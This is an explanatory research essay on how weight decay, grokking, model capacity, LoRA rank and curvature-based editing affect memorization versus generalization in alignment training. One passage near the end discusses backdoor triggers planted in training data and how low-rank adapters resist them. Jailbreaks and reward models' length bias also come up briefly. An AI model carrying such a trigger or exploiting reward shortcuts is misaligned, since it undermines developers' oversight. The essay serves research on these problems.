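Varied data makes a shortcut give wrong answers during training. Weight decay penalizes memorizing answers by shrinking the parameters, without changing the data. The best evidence that this can turn a memorizing network into a generalizing one comes from grokking, in which a network learns a general rule long after it has fitted its training examples. Nearly all of that evidence is about arithmetic. Weight decay also favors the rule that fits the data with the smallest weights, and when a model is learning a value, that rule may be a shortcut.

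### Generalization after a million steps

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in arithmetic tables. The best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 much as hours wrap around at 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to learn from the entries how the symbols were related. It trained on half of the table and got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. But it showed little sign of generalizing to the other half before step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right.

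The loss on the held-out entries started rising after about 100 steps and kept rising until about step 100,000. Early stopping, the usual rule of ending training when held-out loss gets worse, would therefore have kept a network that had only memorized the training entries.

Longer training does not always lead to generalization, though. When the operation was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Having less data can also delay generalization. On a task about permutations of five objects, when networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%.

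The million-step run used no weight decay, because Power and colleagues wanted to show how late generalization could come. On the permutation task, they trained each network for 100,000 steps and compared several interventions. Weight decay helped most, and networks trained with it needed less than half as many examples as those trained with most of the alternatives. One alternative was dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's activations (here 10%) at each step to keep any answer from depending on a single activation.

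Weight decay that pulls a network's parameters toward their starting values worked nearly as well as the usual kind, which pulls them toward zero. It would probably suit fine-tuning better, since pulling a pretrained model's parameters toward zero also gradually erases what the model learned in pretraining.

### A rule hidden under stored answers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of all sums modulo 113. The network eventually treated addition as rotation: it represented each number as a set of angles, added the angles, and gave each possible answer c a logit of roughly

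$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where a and b are the numbers to add and the α's are fixed weights. The network used five values of k. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, at least some of the cosines are well below 1, and the logit is lower.

Knowing the formula, the researchers could remove the rule from the network at any point in training, or remove everything except the rule. This revealed three phases:

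| Phase | Passes through the data | Training loss without the rule | Loss with the rule alone | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

By about pass 9,400 the network had built the rule, but it still got new sums wrong because the machinery that stored the training answers also affected its output on them. Performance jumped when weight decay removed that machinery. This is the clearest support for the hypothesis so far, since removing memorized material directly improved generalization. But the improvement depended on the network already having the rule, which weight decay had probably helped to build. Without weight decay or some other regularizer, the networks did not grok at all. With enough data,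 the loss on training sums and new sums fell together, so generalization was not delayed.

### Why storage gets more expensive and the rule does not

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason why weight decay favors the rule. The network minimizes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{data}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the first term is the ordinary training loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of weight decay. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower the first term by becoming more confident. That takes larger logits, which take larger parameters, which raise the second term. A circuit is a part of the network that computes answers in one particular way, and it is efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. When two circuits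 both fit the data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

Each new training example gives a memorizing circuit one more answer to store, so it needs larger parameters to make equally confident predictions. A circuit that computes the rule already gets the new example right and needs no change. Memorizing therefore requires smaller parameters than computing the rule when the dataset is very small, but larger ones when it is large. Varma and colleagues call the crossover point the critical dataset size.

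Grokking also requires the network to learn the rule more slowly than it memorizes. In a simulation where the network did both at the same speed, it generalized from the start.

To check the central claim, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the rule. The parameter size needed to produce a given logit grew with the dataset in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the others.

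The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalize. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly from all 12,769 sums and continued training them on a small subset, which was still consistent with the rule. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero, because memorizing a few hundred answers took smaller weights than computing the rule. They call this ungrokking. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the subset size at which it happened, which fits the theory that weight decay affects how fast a network switches circuits but not which circuit needs smaller weights. A developer who follows a large alignment dataset with a small one could in principle run into the same problem.

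The critical dataset size depended on what the network had already learned. One network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 training sums to reach roughly 70% accuracy on new ones, while networks that already had the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. A pretrained model with a concept of harm may have a similar head start.

### The cheapest rule may be the shortcut

Varma and colleagues consider two circuits, one that stores answers and one that computes the rule. The requests from earlier sections allow a third, which refuses on wording and stores the exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wording rule costs 5 units of parameter size, judging harm costs 50, and storing one request costs 1. If costs simply add up, the three solutions compare as follows:

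| Training data | Store every request | Use wording, store exceptions | Judge harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests, no exceptions | 1,000 | 5 | 50 |
| 1,000 requests, 20 exceptions | 1,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 10,000 requests, 20 exceptions | 10,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 1,000 requests, 100 exceptions | 1,000 | 105 | 50 |

Storing everything has the highest penalty in every row, so weight decay does discourage pure memorization. But judging harm has the lowest penalty only in the last row. Adding 9,000 ordinary requests changes nothing, because the wording rule handles them with no added penalty. Judging harm has the lowest penalty once there are more than 45 exceptions that the model would otherwise have to store one by one. Sagawa and colleagues' theorem about small weights and rare exceptions follows the same logic.

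Strong weight decay can also suppress the intended feature itself. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a model much like Bayat and colleagues' but without the spurious attribute. Each example has a core feature of size ε that always gives the right label, plus many noise features. When there are more examples than noise features, the share of the prediction that rests on the core feature ends up at

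$$\theta_* = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon q}\right)$$

where λ is the strength of weight decay and q, between 0 and 1, is the part of the training labels that the noise features can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, q is about 0.1. If ε is 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 is enough to bring the share to zero, and the network ends up not using the core feature at all. If ε is 0.1, the same weight decay leaves the share at 0.9.

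A model needs large weights to use a feature it represents weakly, and weight decay penalizes large weights. Whether this matters for values depends on how strongly the pretrained model represents the purpose of a request compared with its wording. The model is unlikely to represent purpose more strongly than a word like "bomb", and it may represent purpose even more weakly when a request describes an elaborate fraud in polite language.

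### How much weight decay is enough?

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran the largest of these comparisons, training small networks on modular arithmetic with 384 combinations of settings. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. Among those, the time T that it took followed roughly

$$T \propto D^{-2.04}\,\lambda^{-0.64}$$

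with the other settings fixed, where D is the share of the table used for training. Doubling the data made generalization about four times faster, and doubling weight decay made it about 1.6 times faster. The two partly substituted for each other, so weight decay mattered less when data was plentiful. The network's width mattered little.

Kataria also conjectures that networks stay stuck in memorization below a critical weight decay strength of about 1.0. That seems overstated, because somewhat under 60% of the networks trained at a tenth of that strength still generalized.

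In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) compared a transformer with a multilayer perceptron, a simpler type of network, on addition modulo 97 at different strengths of weight decay. They trained on 20% of the sums and ran each setting three times. The delay in generalization is the number of steps between fitting the training sums and getting 99% of the new ones right. Weight decay strengths are not comparable across the two because the networks used different optimizers.

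| Network | Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Perceptron | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| Perceptron | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| Perceptron | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 5.0 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

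The perceptron memorized its training sums but did not go on to generalize when weight decay was 0.00001. When weight decay was 0.002, only twice the best setting, it could not fit the training sums. Only the perceptron needed a narrow range of weight decay, though Manir and Rupa draw this conclusion about grokking in general. The transformer generalized in every run with weight decay from 0.1 to 5.0.

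Whether and when a network generalized also depended heavily on its random starting point. In one set of five perceptron runs that differed only in that starting point, all five had fitted the training sums by step 2,000. Four then generalized after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalized by step 400,000. Training accuracy did not indicate which runs would generalize.

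### Losing the rule again, and learning it without weight decay

Generalization can also disappear if training continues on the same data. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a perceptron without weight decay on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and fell to about 50% by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. (The abstract describes the fall as a return to chance, which would be 10% for ten digits.) The network's first layer had developed patterns shaped like particular digits, which the researchers interpret as memorized prototypes. With weight decay, the drop was much smaller.

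Weight decay did not reliably stop transformers from losing an arithmetic rule they had already learned. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained 20 transformers for 20,000 passes, five at each of four strengths of weight decay. All five kept their accuracy at the weakest setting, 0.1, compared with four at 0.5, three at 1.0 and four at 2.0. The remaining four networks lost the rule even though weight decay was on the whole time. With so few runs, the differences between settings could easily be chance.

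Networks can also grok without weight decay, as one did in the original million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that training without weight decay still has a weaker bias toward efficient circuits.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and reject weight decay as the main explanation. They trained a student network to match the output probabilities of a teacher that had already grokked the same operation with a different modulus. Without weight decay, the student generalized from 20% of the table, which is too little for ordinary training to work, and it did so while its parameters were growing. However, the teacher had already learned the rule, and passing on a rule may not require the same conditions as discovering one. Networks trained on 30% of the table without a teacher or weight decay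 did not generalize within 15,000 steps.

### Outside arithmetic

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The main way to induce or eliminate it is to change the size of the parameters at the start of training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression, and induced it on arithmetic tasks by adding input dimensions that contained only spurious information. The long delay before generalization therefore depends partly on how researchers set up the experiment, and a language model that starts fine-tuning from sensible pretrained parameters may show little delay.

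The closest thing to grokking in language-model pretraining is a lag in learning grammar. A model in pretraining sees most text only once, so there is no fixed training set to compare with held-out examples. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They sorted the pairs by whether either version of the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical had appeared word for word in the training text. Models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on pairs with familiar phrases than on the others.

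This is consistent with models learning particular phrases first and the pattern behind them later, but it is weak evidence for anything more. The researchers started from 67 sets of sentence pairs and kept five where they could measure a lag. A sixth met their other criteria but showed no lag. A model never trained on "this sketches" had still been trained on thousands of other phrases that follow the same rule. Familiar phrases also probably contain more common words, which could make them easier for reasons unrelated to memorization. The experiment did not test whether weight decay shortens the lag.

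### Could a model grok a value?

Modular addition is a nearly ideal case because one exact rule fits every example and all the labels are correct. Varma and colleagues add that the transition is sudden only when there are no circuits between the memorizing and general ones. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

A model learning values can rely on rules about wording, topic and tone, which fall between memorizing each request and judging harm. It can learn these rules quickly, and they are right most of the time. Annotators also disagree, so no compact rule fits every label, and the model must either memorize the labels that don't fit or get them wrong.

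The arithmetic networks also trained for far longer, with much stronger weight decay. With the usual optimizer, each step shrinks a parameter by the learning rate times the weight decay. For Nanda and colleagues' network that was 0.1% per step, so by pass 9,400, a parameter with no gradient from the loss to counteract the decay would have shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. In a fine-tuning run with a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the total shrinkage is about 0.1%. Weight decay at that level can't remove memorized examples, whatever its effect in arithmetic. Making it a thousand times stronger would give it a substantial effect, but would also erase some of what the model learned in pretraining, unless it pulled parameters toward their pretrained values instead of toward zero.

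It is also harder to tell when a model has learned a general rule about harm, because nobody has a formula for harm. In arithmetic, researchers can check every entry left out of training, and Nanda and colleagues could track the rule before it affected behavior because they knew its exact formula.

The remaining entries are also an ordinary held-out test, because they come from the same table as the training data. A change of modulus is closer to an out-of-distribution test, and Singh and colleagues' students had to train on the new modulus to handle it. Grokking shows that a network can move from storing examples to following a rule within one kind of problem. The arithmetic experiments don't test whether a value learned from chat requests carries over to work as an agent.

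Generalization is delayed in modular addition because the network has to learn the operation from scratch, which is slow. Language models have one advantage here, since a pretrained model may already be able to judge harm. If so, it could use that ability from the first steps of alignment training, without going through a memorizing phase first.

Training for longer would matter more for choices that the model can't infer from pretraining, such as whether to help a woman in hiding deceive her ex-husband's family. But an alignment dataset may have only a handful of examples of such a choice. By Varma and colleagues' reasoning, a model can memorize so few examples with a smaller weight norm than it would need to learn a rule.

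### Regularization in alignment training

The experiments on language models described so far bear on this only indirectly. The closest to prolonged safety training is López-Ávila and colleagues' run of up to 12 passes through the data, in which later checkpoints sometimes over-refused less but gave more unsafe answers. If the model had been grokking a value, both over-refusal and safety should have improved. However, 12 passes is very few compared with the arithmetic experiments. Kopiczko and colleagues' much longer runs improved performance on reasoning problems, but the gains came while the model was memorizing its examples, not after it had stopped relying on them.

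Early stopping looks risky for values because networks tend to learn the shortcut before the exceptions. In Sagawa and colleagues' image experiments, early stopping helped only when combined with extra weight on the worst-performing group.

Dropout might work better against memorized answers stored in a few channels. You et al. found that a few channels in an image classifier had an outsized effect on its training exceptions, and a network can't rely on so few if dropout keeps switching them off at random. But the network could respond by spreading the stored answers over more channels, and dropout doesn't favor learning to judge by harm over learning to judge by wording.

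Reward models are a good place to test all this, because their training objective closely resembles the one in Varma and colleagues' theory. The standard loss for a pair of responses is

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

where r is the score that the model gives a response and σ turns the difference into a probability. The loss is about 0.13 when the scores differ by 2 and 0.02 when they differ by 4. It never reaches zero, so the model can always gain by widening the margin. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that this is why reward models memorize pairs in which people had a strong preference.

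Weight decay penalizes wide margins, so it should reduce that memorization. But a preference for longer responses widens the margin on many pairs at once, which makes it very efficient in Varma and colleagues' sense. Verhoeven and colleagues' models had to memorize the pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and weight decay might remove the memorization of those pairs first. If so, stronger weight decay would make a reward model memorize less but become more biased toward longer responses. Researchers could check this by training the same reward model at several strengths of weight decay and testing each version on new pairs in which the shorter response is better.

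## Model capacity and the removal of memorized content

Weight decay discourages memorization but doesn't rule it out. A firm limit on capacity could, because a model without room to store its examples must fit them another way or get some of them wrong. Researchers can now measure capacity in bits, so they can estimate whether alignment data comes near the limit. Another option is to let the model memorize and then remove what it has stored.

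### Measuring capacity with random data

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on sequences that contained no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a set of 2,048. It takes 11 bits to identify each token, so each sequence carried 704 bits, and knowing one sequence didn't help predict another. If a model predicted its training sequences better than chance, it must have stored information about them. The researchers trained small transformers for a million steps on datasets of increasing size and added up the stored bits.

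The total amount memorized grew with the dataset and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, where generalizing is possible. Predictions on held-out text got worse as the dataset approached a model's capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. The turning point depended on the ratio of data to capacity, which suggests that the extra data alone did not cause the improvement. One theory in the paper is that a model without room for each text is "forced to share information between datapoints to save capacity". This theory is close to the first step of the hypothesis about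 values, but the experiment did not test the mechanism directly. The held-out text also came from the same source as the training text, so learning a shortcut would have improved the predictions too.

### The race between memorizing and generalizing

A network can also generalize long before it has used up its capacity to memorize. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number p, using half of the division table for training. They counted the epochs (passes through the data) until a network got 99% of the held-out divisions right. To measure how long memorizing takes when there is no rule to find, they also trained networks of the same size on random labels containing the same number of bits, and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 99%.

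The largest networks memorized their training examples first and generalized later, as in other grokking experiments. Smaller ones generalized without delay, even when they had well over the capacity needed to memorize the dataset, because learning the rule was faster than memorizing the answers.

The time to memorize depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the data would fill. Song and Ye fitted it with

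$$T_{\text{mem}} = 12.068\, e^{11.109 f}, \qquad f = \frac{\text{bits in the dataset}}{\text{capacity in bits}}$$

for values of f between 0.018 and 0.513. When p is 113, half of the table is 6,328 examples. The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols, which takes about 6.85 bits, so the dataset contains about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye's networks stored 0.785 bits per parameter, which means that about 55,000 parameters would be enough to hold every answer. A network with 200,000 parameters has a capacity of 157,000 bits, so f is 0.276 and memorizing takes about 259 epochs. With a million parameters, f is 0.055 and memorizing takes about 22.

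Larger networks also generalize faster, but the gain is smaller than for memorization. The table compares memorization and generalization times, using the paper's separate fit for generalization. It also includes a second fit for memorization, which Song and Ye used when comparing the two.

| Parameters | Epochs to memorize, first fit | Epochs to memorize, second fit | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
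| 200,000 | 259 | about 210 | about 120 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | about 7 | about 20 |

By these curves, the smaller network learns the rule before it memorizes the training data. The larger one memorizes first under the second fit, and does both at nearly the same time under the first. The prediction is only approximate, because delayed generalization typically began in networks about a third smaller than the size at which the measured times for memorizing and learning the rule crossed. For p = 113, networks with about 138,000 parameters already generalized at least two epochs late in every run, so a network with 200,000 probably would too. The scoring of memorization may explain part of the error, since the researchers measured training accuracy with dropout on, and memorization times were 2 to 14 times shorter with it off.

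Song and Ye suggest that memorization slows as a network fills up because examples that share parameters interfere with one another. A capacity limit could therefore favor a general rule well before the network is full. But slower memorization helps any rule the network can learn quickly, and in alignment training that could be a rule about wording.

### How much room does alignment data need?

Suppose an alignment dataset has 30 million tokens, or 60,000 conversations of 500 tokens each. Seventeen bits are enough to pick any token from a vocabulary of 131,072, so the dataset contains at most 510 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits. The data would take up less than 2% of that. Other assumptions change the figure but not the conclusion:

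| Dataset | Bits per token | Capacity per parameter | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million tokens | 17 | 3.6 bits | 1.8% |
| 30 million tokens | 17 | 0.785 bits | 8.1% |
| 30 million tokens | 2 | 3.6 bits | 0.2% |
| 470 million tokens | 17 | 3.6 bits | 28% |

The second row uses the lower capacity that Song and Ye measured with dropout and strong weight decay. The third assumes the pretrained model already predicts the text well and needs only 2 more bits per token, an invented figure, but more realistic than 17. The last row estimates the size of OLMo 2's SFT dataset, assuming its 939,000 examples average 500 tokens.

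The calculation assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to model size, although Morris and colleagues measured it only in models with up to about 20 million parameters. It also assumes that training lasts long enough for the model to use its capacity. A few passes through the data may not be enough, but Kopiczko and colleagues' models had fully memorized their examples after 32 passes.

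The most doubtful assumption is that a pretrained model has free space. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than it could store. Fine-tuning can apparently reuse occupied space, at least in small models. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) pretrained a model with 2.2 million parameters on Wikipedia text and then fine-tuned all its parameters on random sequences. The model stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as a model trained from scratch. This measurement doesn't show how much of its earlier knowledge the model lost.

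Limited capacity therefore doesn't force an ordinary language model to generalize from alignment data. The data also wouldn't fill enough of the model to slow memorization much. If Song and Ye's curve applied to language models, which nobody has established, filling 1.8% of capacity would make memorization slower by a factor of only about 1.2 compared with a model of unlimited size.

### Can a small adapter impose a limit?

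Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r} BA$$

where a is a fixed scale and B and A are thin matrices whose shared dimension r is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million parameters. A rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072, and a rank-1 adapter has 8,192.

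Tan and colleagues applied the random-sequence test to such adapters and found that they stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on their small model. Storage also depended on which layers the adapter was attached to. With about 37,000 parameters, an adapter on the MLP layers, which process each token position separately, stored 1.5 times as much as one on the attention layers, which combine information across positions.

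A rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 80 million bits, less than a sixth of the 510 million needed in the worst case. It therefore couldn't memorize random text of that length. But 80 million bits is about 2.7 bits per token, so the adapter could hold the whole dataset if the pretrained model already predicted the responses well.

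Storing the exceptions to a shortcut takes far less room. In the dataset of 1,000 requests, specifying which 100 are exceptions takes

$$\log_2 \binom{1000}{100} \approx 464 \text{ bits}$$

At 2 bits per parameter, storing the exceptions takes 232 parameters, far fewer than a rank-1 adapter for a single large matrix contains. Real storage may be less efficient, since the adapter also has to recognize each request, but any adapter of ordinary size is still large enough to memorize the exceptions.

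A model with room to memorize won't necessarily use it. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. By the same estimate, it could hold over 4 million bits. To measure memorization, they took the gap between how well the adapter predicted training answers and held-out answers, then subtracted the same gap for adapters trained on other additions. After SFT, the adapter had stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples. After GRPO, a common RL method, it had stored about 57 at similar accuracy. The base model already got 77% of the additions right, so there was little need to memorize.

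The results were different for answers that the model could not work out. When the researchers planted random two-digit codes in another dataset, SFT stored 92% of the information in them. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so rarely received a reward. In alignment training, RL might similarly fail to teach a choice that the model almost never makes unprompted, such as helping the woman in hiding deceive her ex-husband's family. The model would then memorize less but also miss part of the intended value.

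### Adapter rank and generalization

A higher LoRA rank generally allows more memorization. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Llama model memorized almost no medical records at rank 4. At rank 1,024, it memorized nearly half of those that appeared ten times in training. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) likewise found that adapters have a finite capacity that grows with rank. Factors other than rank can also limit memorization. In *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), memorization stopped increasing at about rank 50, even though the data contained more than enough to memorize.

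The effect of rank on generalization is less consistent. The highest rank did not give the best accuracy in the medical-record experiment, but a lower rank isn't always better. *ProFit* (2026) varied the rank from 4 to 1,024 and found that ordinary SFT worked worst at medium ranks.

Low rank seems most useful when some labels are wrong. Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, randomly changed the labels of some news articles and trained adapters to classify them by topic. Adapters of rank 2 or 4 could not fit all the wrong labels, while those of rank 32 or 64 could fit nearly all of them. With 30% of the labels changed, rank 8 worked best. Steele's theory also predicts that the best rank falls as the share of wrong labels rises. However, the language experiments used a small classifier and did not directly compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

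Limiting rank had mixed results against attacks on the training data. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found that performance dropped sharply at low ranks when attackers corrupted the data in general, but that low ranks offered more protection against backdoors, in which a planted trigger makes the model misbehave. A trigger is a shortcut, so this result somewhat supports limiting rank. But if attackers plant the trigger in only a few examples, resisting it may be more like failing to learn an exception than rejecting a shortcut that works on most of the data.

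Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) ran the closest test on alignment data in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, training three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved much more of their ability in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers argue that refusal depends on only one or a few directions in a model's internal states, so a very small change can produce it. Full fine-tuning made changes of much higher rank, which interfered with reasoning. The adapters' advantage disappeared when the researchers started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

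These results show that refusal training needs little capacity, but not that low-rank training makes a model refuse for the right reason. The safety tests used harmful requests without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), so a model that refused because of alarming words could have done well on them. Training a model to refuse this way would also take only a small change, since these refusals too could depend on a single direction.

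There is a more general reason to expect low rank to preserve shortcuts. An adapter's update is roughly the sum of the changes that individual examples call for. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) models each of these changes as

$$g_i = g_i^{S} + g_i^{T}$$

where the first part comes from a shortcut, such as a tone or persona that accompanies the task, and the second contains everything else. Changes that many examples share add up, while those specific to single examples partly cancel. A low-rank adapter keeps the largest shared changes, and a shortcut that works on 90% of the examples is likely to be among them.

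### Removing stored text after training

Developers can also try to find and delete what a model has memorized, instead of limiting its storage in advance. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction.

A memorized example tends to have high curvature because a small change to the weights can spoil the stored answer. But different memorized examples depend on different directions in weight space. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one example and 0 for the rest. The first direction has an average curvature of 1, while the second has an average of only 0.1. Removing directions with low average curvature should therefore remove mostly memorized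 material.

Merullo and colleagues passed about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 and recorded the inputs to each MLP weight matrix and the gradients at its output. For each matrix, they computed A, which describes how the inputs vary together, and G, which does the same for the gradients. The main directions of A and G (their eigenvectors, v and u) divide the matrix W into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

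The approximate curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues for uᵢ and vⱼ. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of three layers.

The table compares this edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses a supplied set of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to switch off. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

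| Test | Before | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining passages recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |

The curvature edit worked better than BalancedSubnet on the quotations because it didn't depend on a list of what to forget. BalancedSubnet had trained on similar pretraining passages but not on the quotations. The researchers did use memorized passages to choose which layers the curvature edit would change. A simpler edit based only on the weights was nearly as effective in the larger model.

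The edit also damaged some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the original model had memorized some arithmetic or calculated with precise components that few other tasks use. The edit reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones, and accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Low average curvature therefore identifies components that few examples use, whether or not the model needs them.

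### What removal would do to a value

The same method improved generalization in an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of the pictures, and it memorized most of those labels. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The memorized labels were wrong, and the classifier had already learned a better rule from the other 90% of the data.

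Unlike mislabeled examples, exceptions to a shortcut have correct labels. If a model relies on wording and memorizes the exceptions, deleting what it memorized would make it fail on those exceptions, as it already does on new ones. Removing memorized answers helped Nanda and colleagues' arithmetic network because the network had already learned the rule. But removal can't make a model act on a judgment about harm that training never connected to its behavior.

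It might even remove part of the intended value. Merullo and colleagues calculated average curvature on text resembling pretraining data, where refusals are presumably rare. Components that produce refusals could look like memorized material for that reason alone. Calculating curvature on alignment data might avoid this, but a rare choice between conflicting values could still look like an obscure fact. The main comparison covers recitation, facts, arithmetic and reasoning, so it provides no evidence about refusals or values.

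Separating memorized material during training may have an advantage because the model can still learn something else in its place. Steele's method trains two adapters, of ranks 4 and 16, on the same data. If the larger adapter fits an example much better than the smaller one, the example probably required memorization. On the news articles with 30% wrong labels, about 91% of the examples the method flagged were mislabeled, and it flagged about 91% of all mislabeled examples. However, the resulting classifier was no more accurate than one from ordinary training, at about 91.5%.

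On alignment data, the same comparison might flag both annotators' mistakes and correct exceptions to a shortcut. Discarding everything it flagged would remove the examples that contradict the shortcut. A developer could instead have people check the flagged examples, discard the mistakes and add more examples like the correct exceptions. This would use memorization to find cases where the shortcut fails, much as Bayat and colleagues' training method uses held-out predictions.

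## What later training erases

Merullo and colleagues removed memorized material deliberately, but ordinary training also removes some of it, because updates that fit new data change parameters that older examples depend on. If details of individual examples disappear first, further training could leave a model that keeps the value but not the stored examples. It could also erase the value, or leave only a shortcut.

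### Examples that networks keep forgetting

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often image classifiers forgot examples they had learned. They recorded a forgetting event when a network classified a training picture correctly and then got it wrong the next time the picture came up. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the pictures had no forgetting events in any of five training runs, compared with 31.3% in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles.

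The networks mostly forgot pictures that had little in common with the others. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the mislabeled pictures had the most forgetting events, and the network either never learned each one or forgot it at least once. In another experiment, a network trained alternately on 5,000 pictures with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one. Training on the first set badly hurt accuracy on the second, but training on the second barely affected accuracy on the first.

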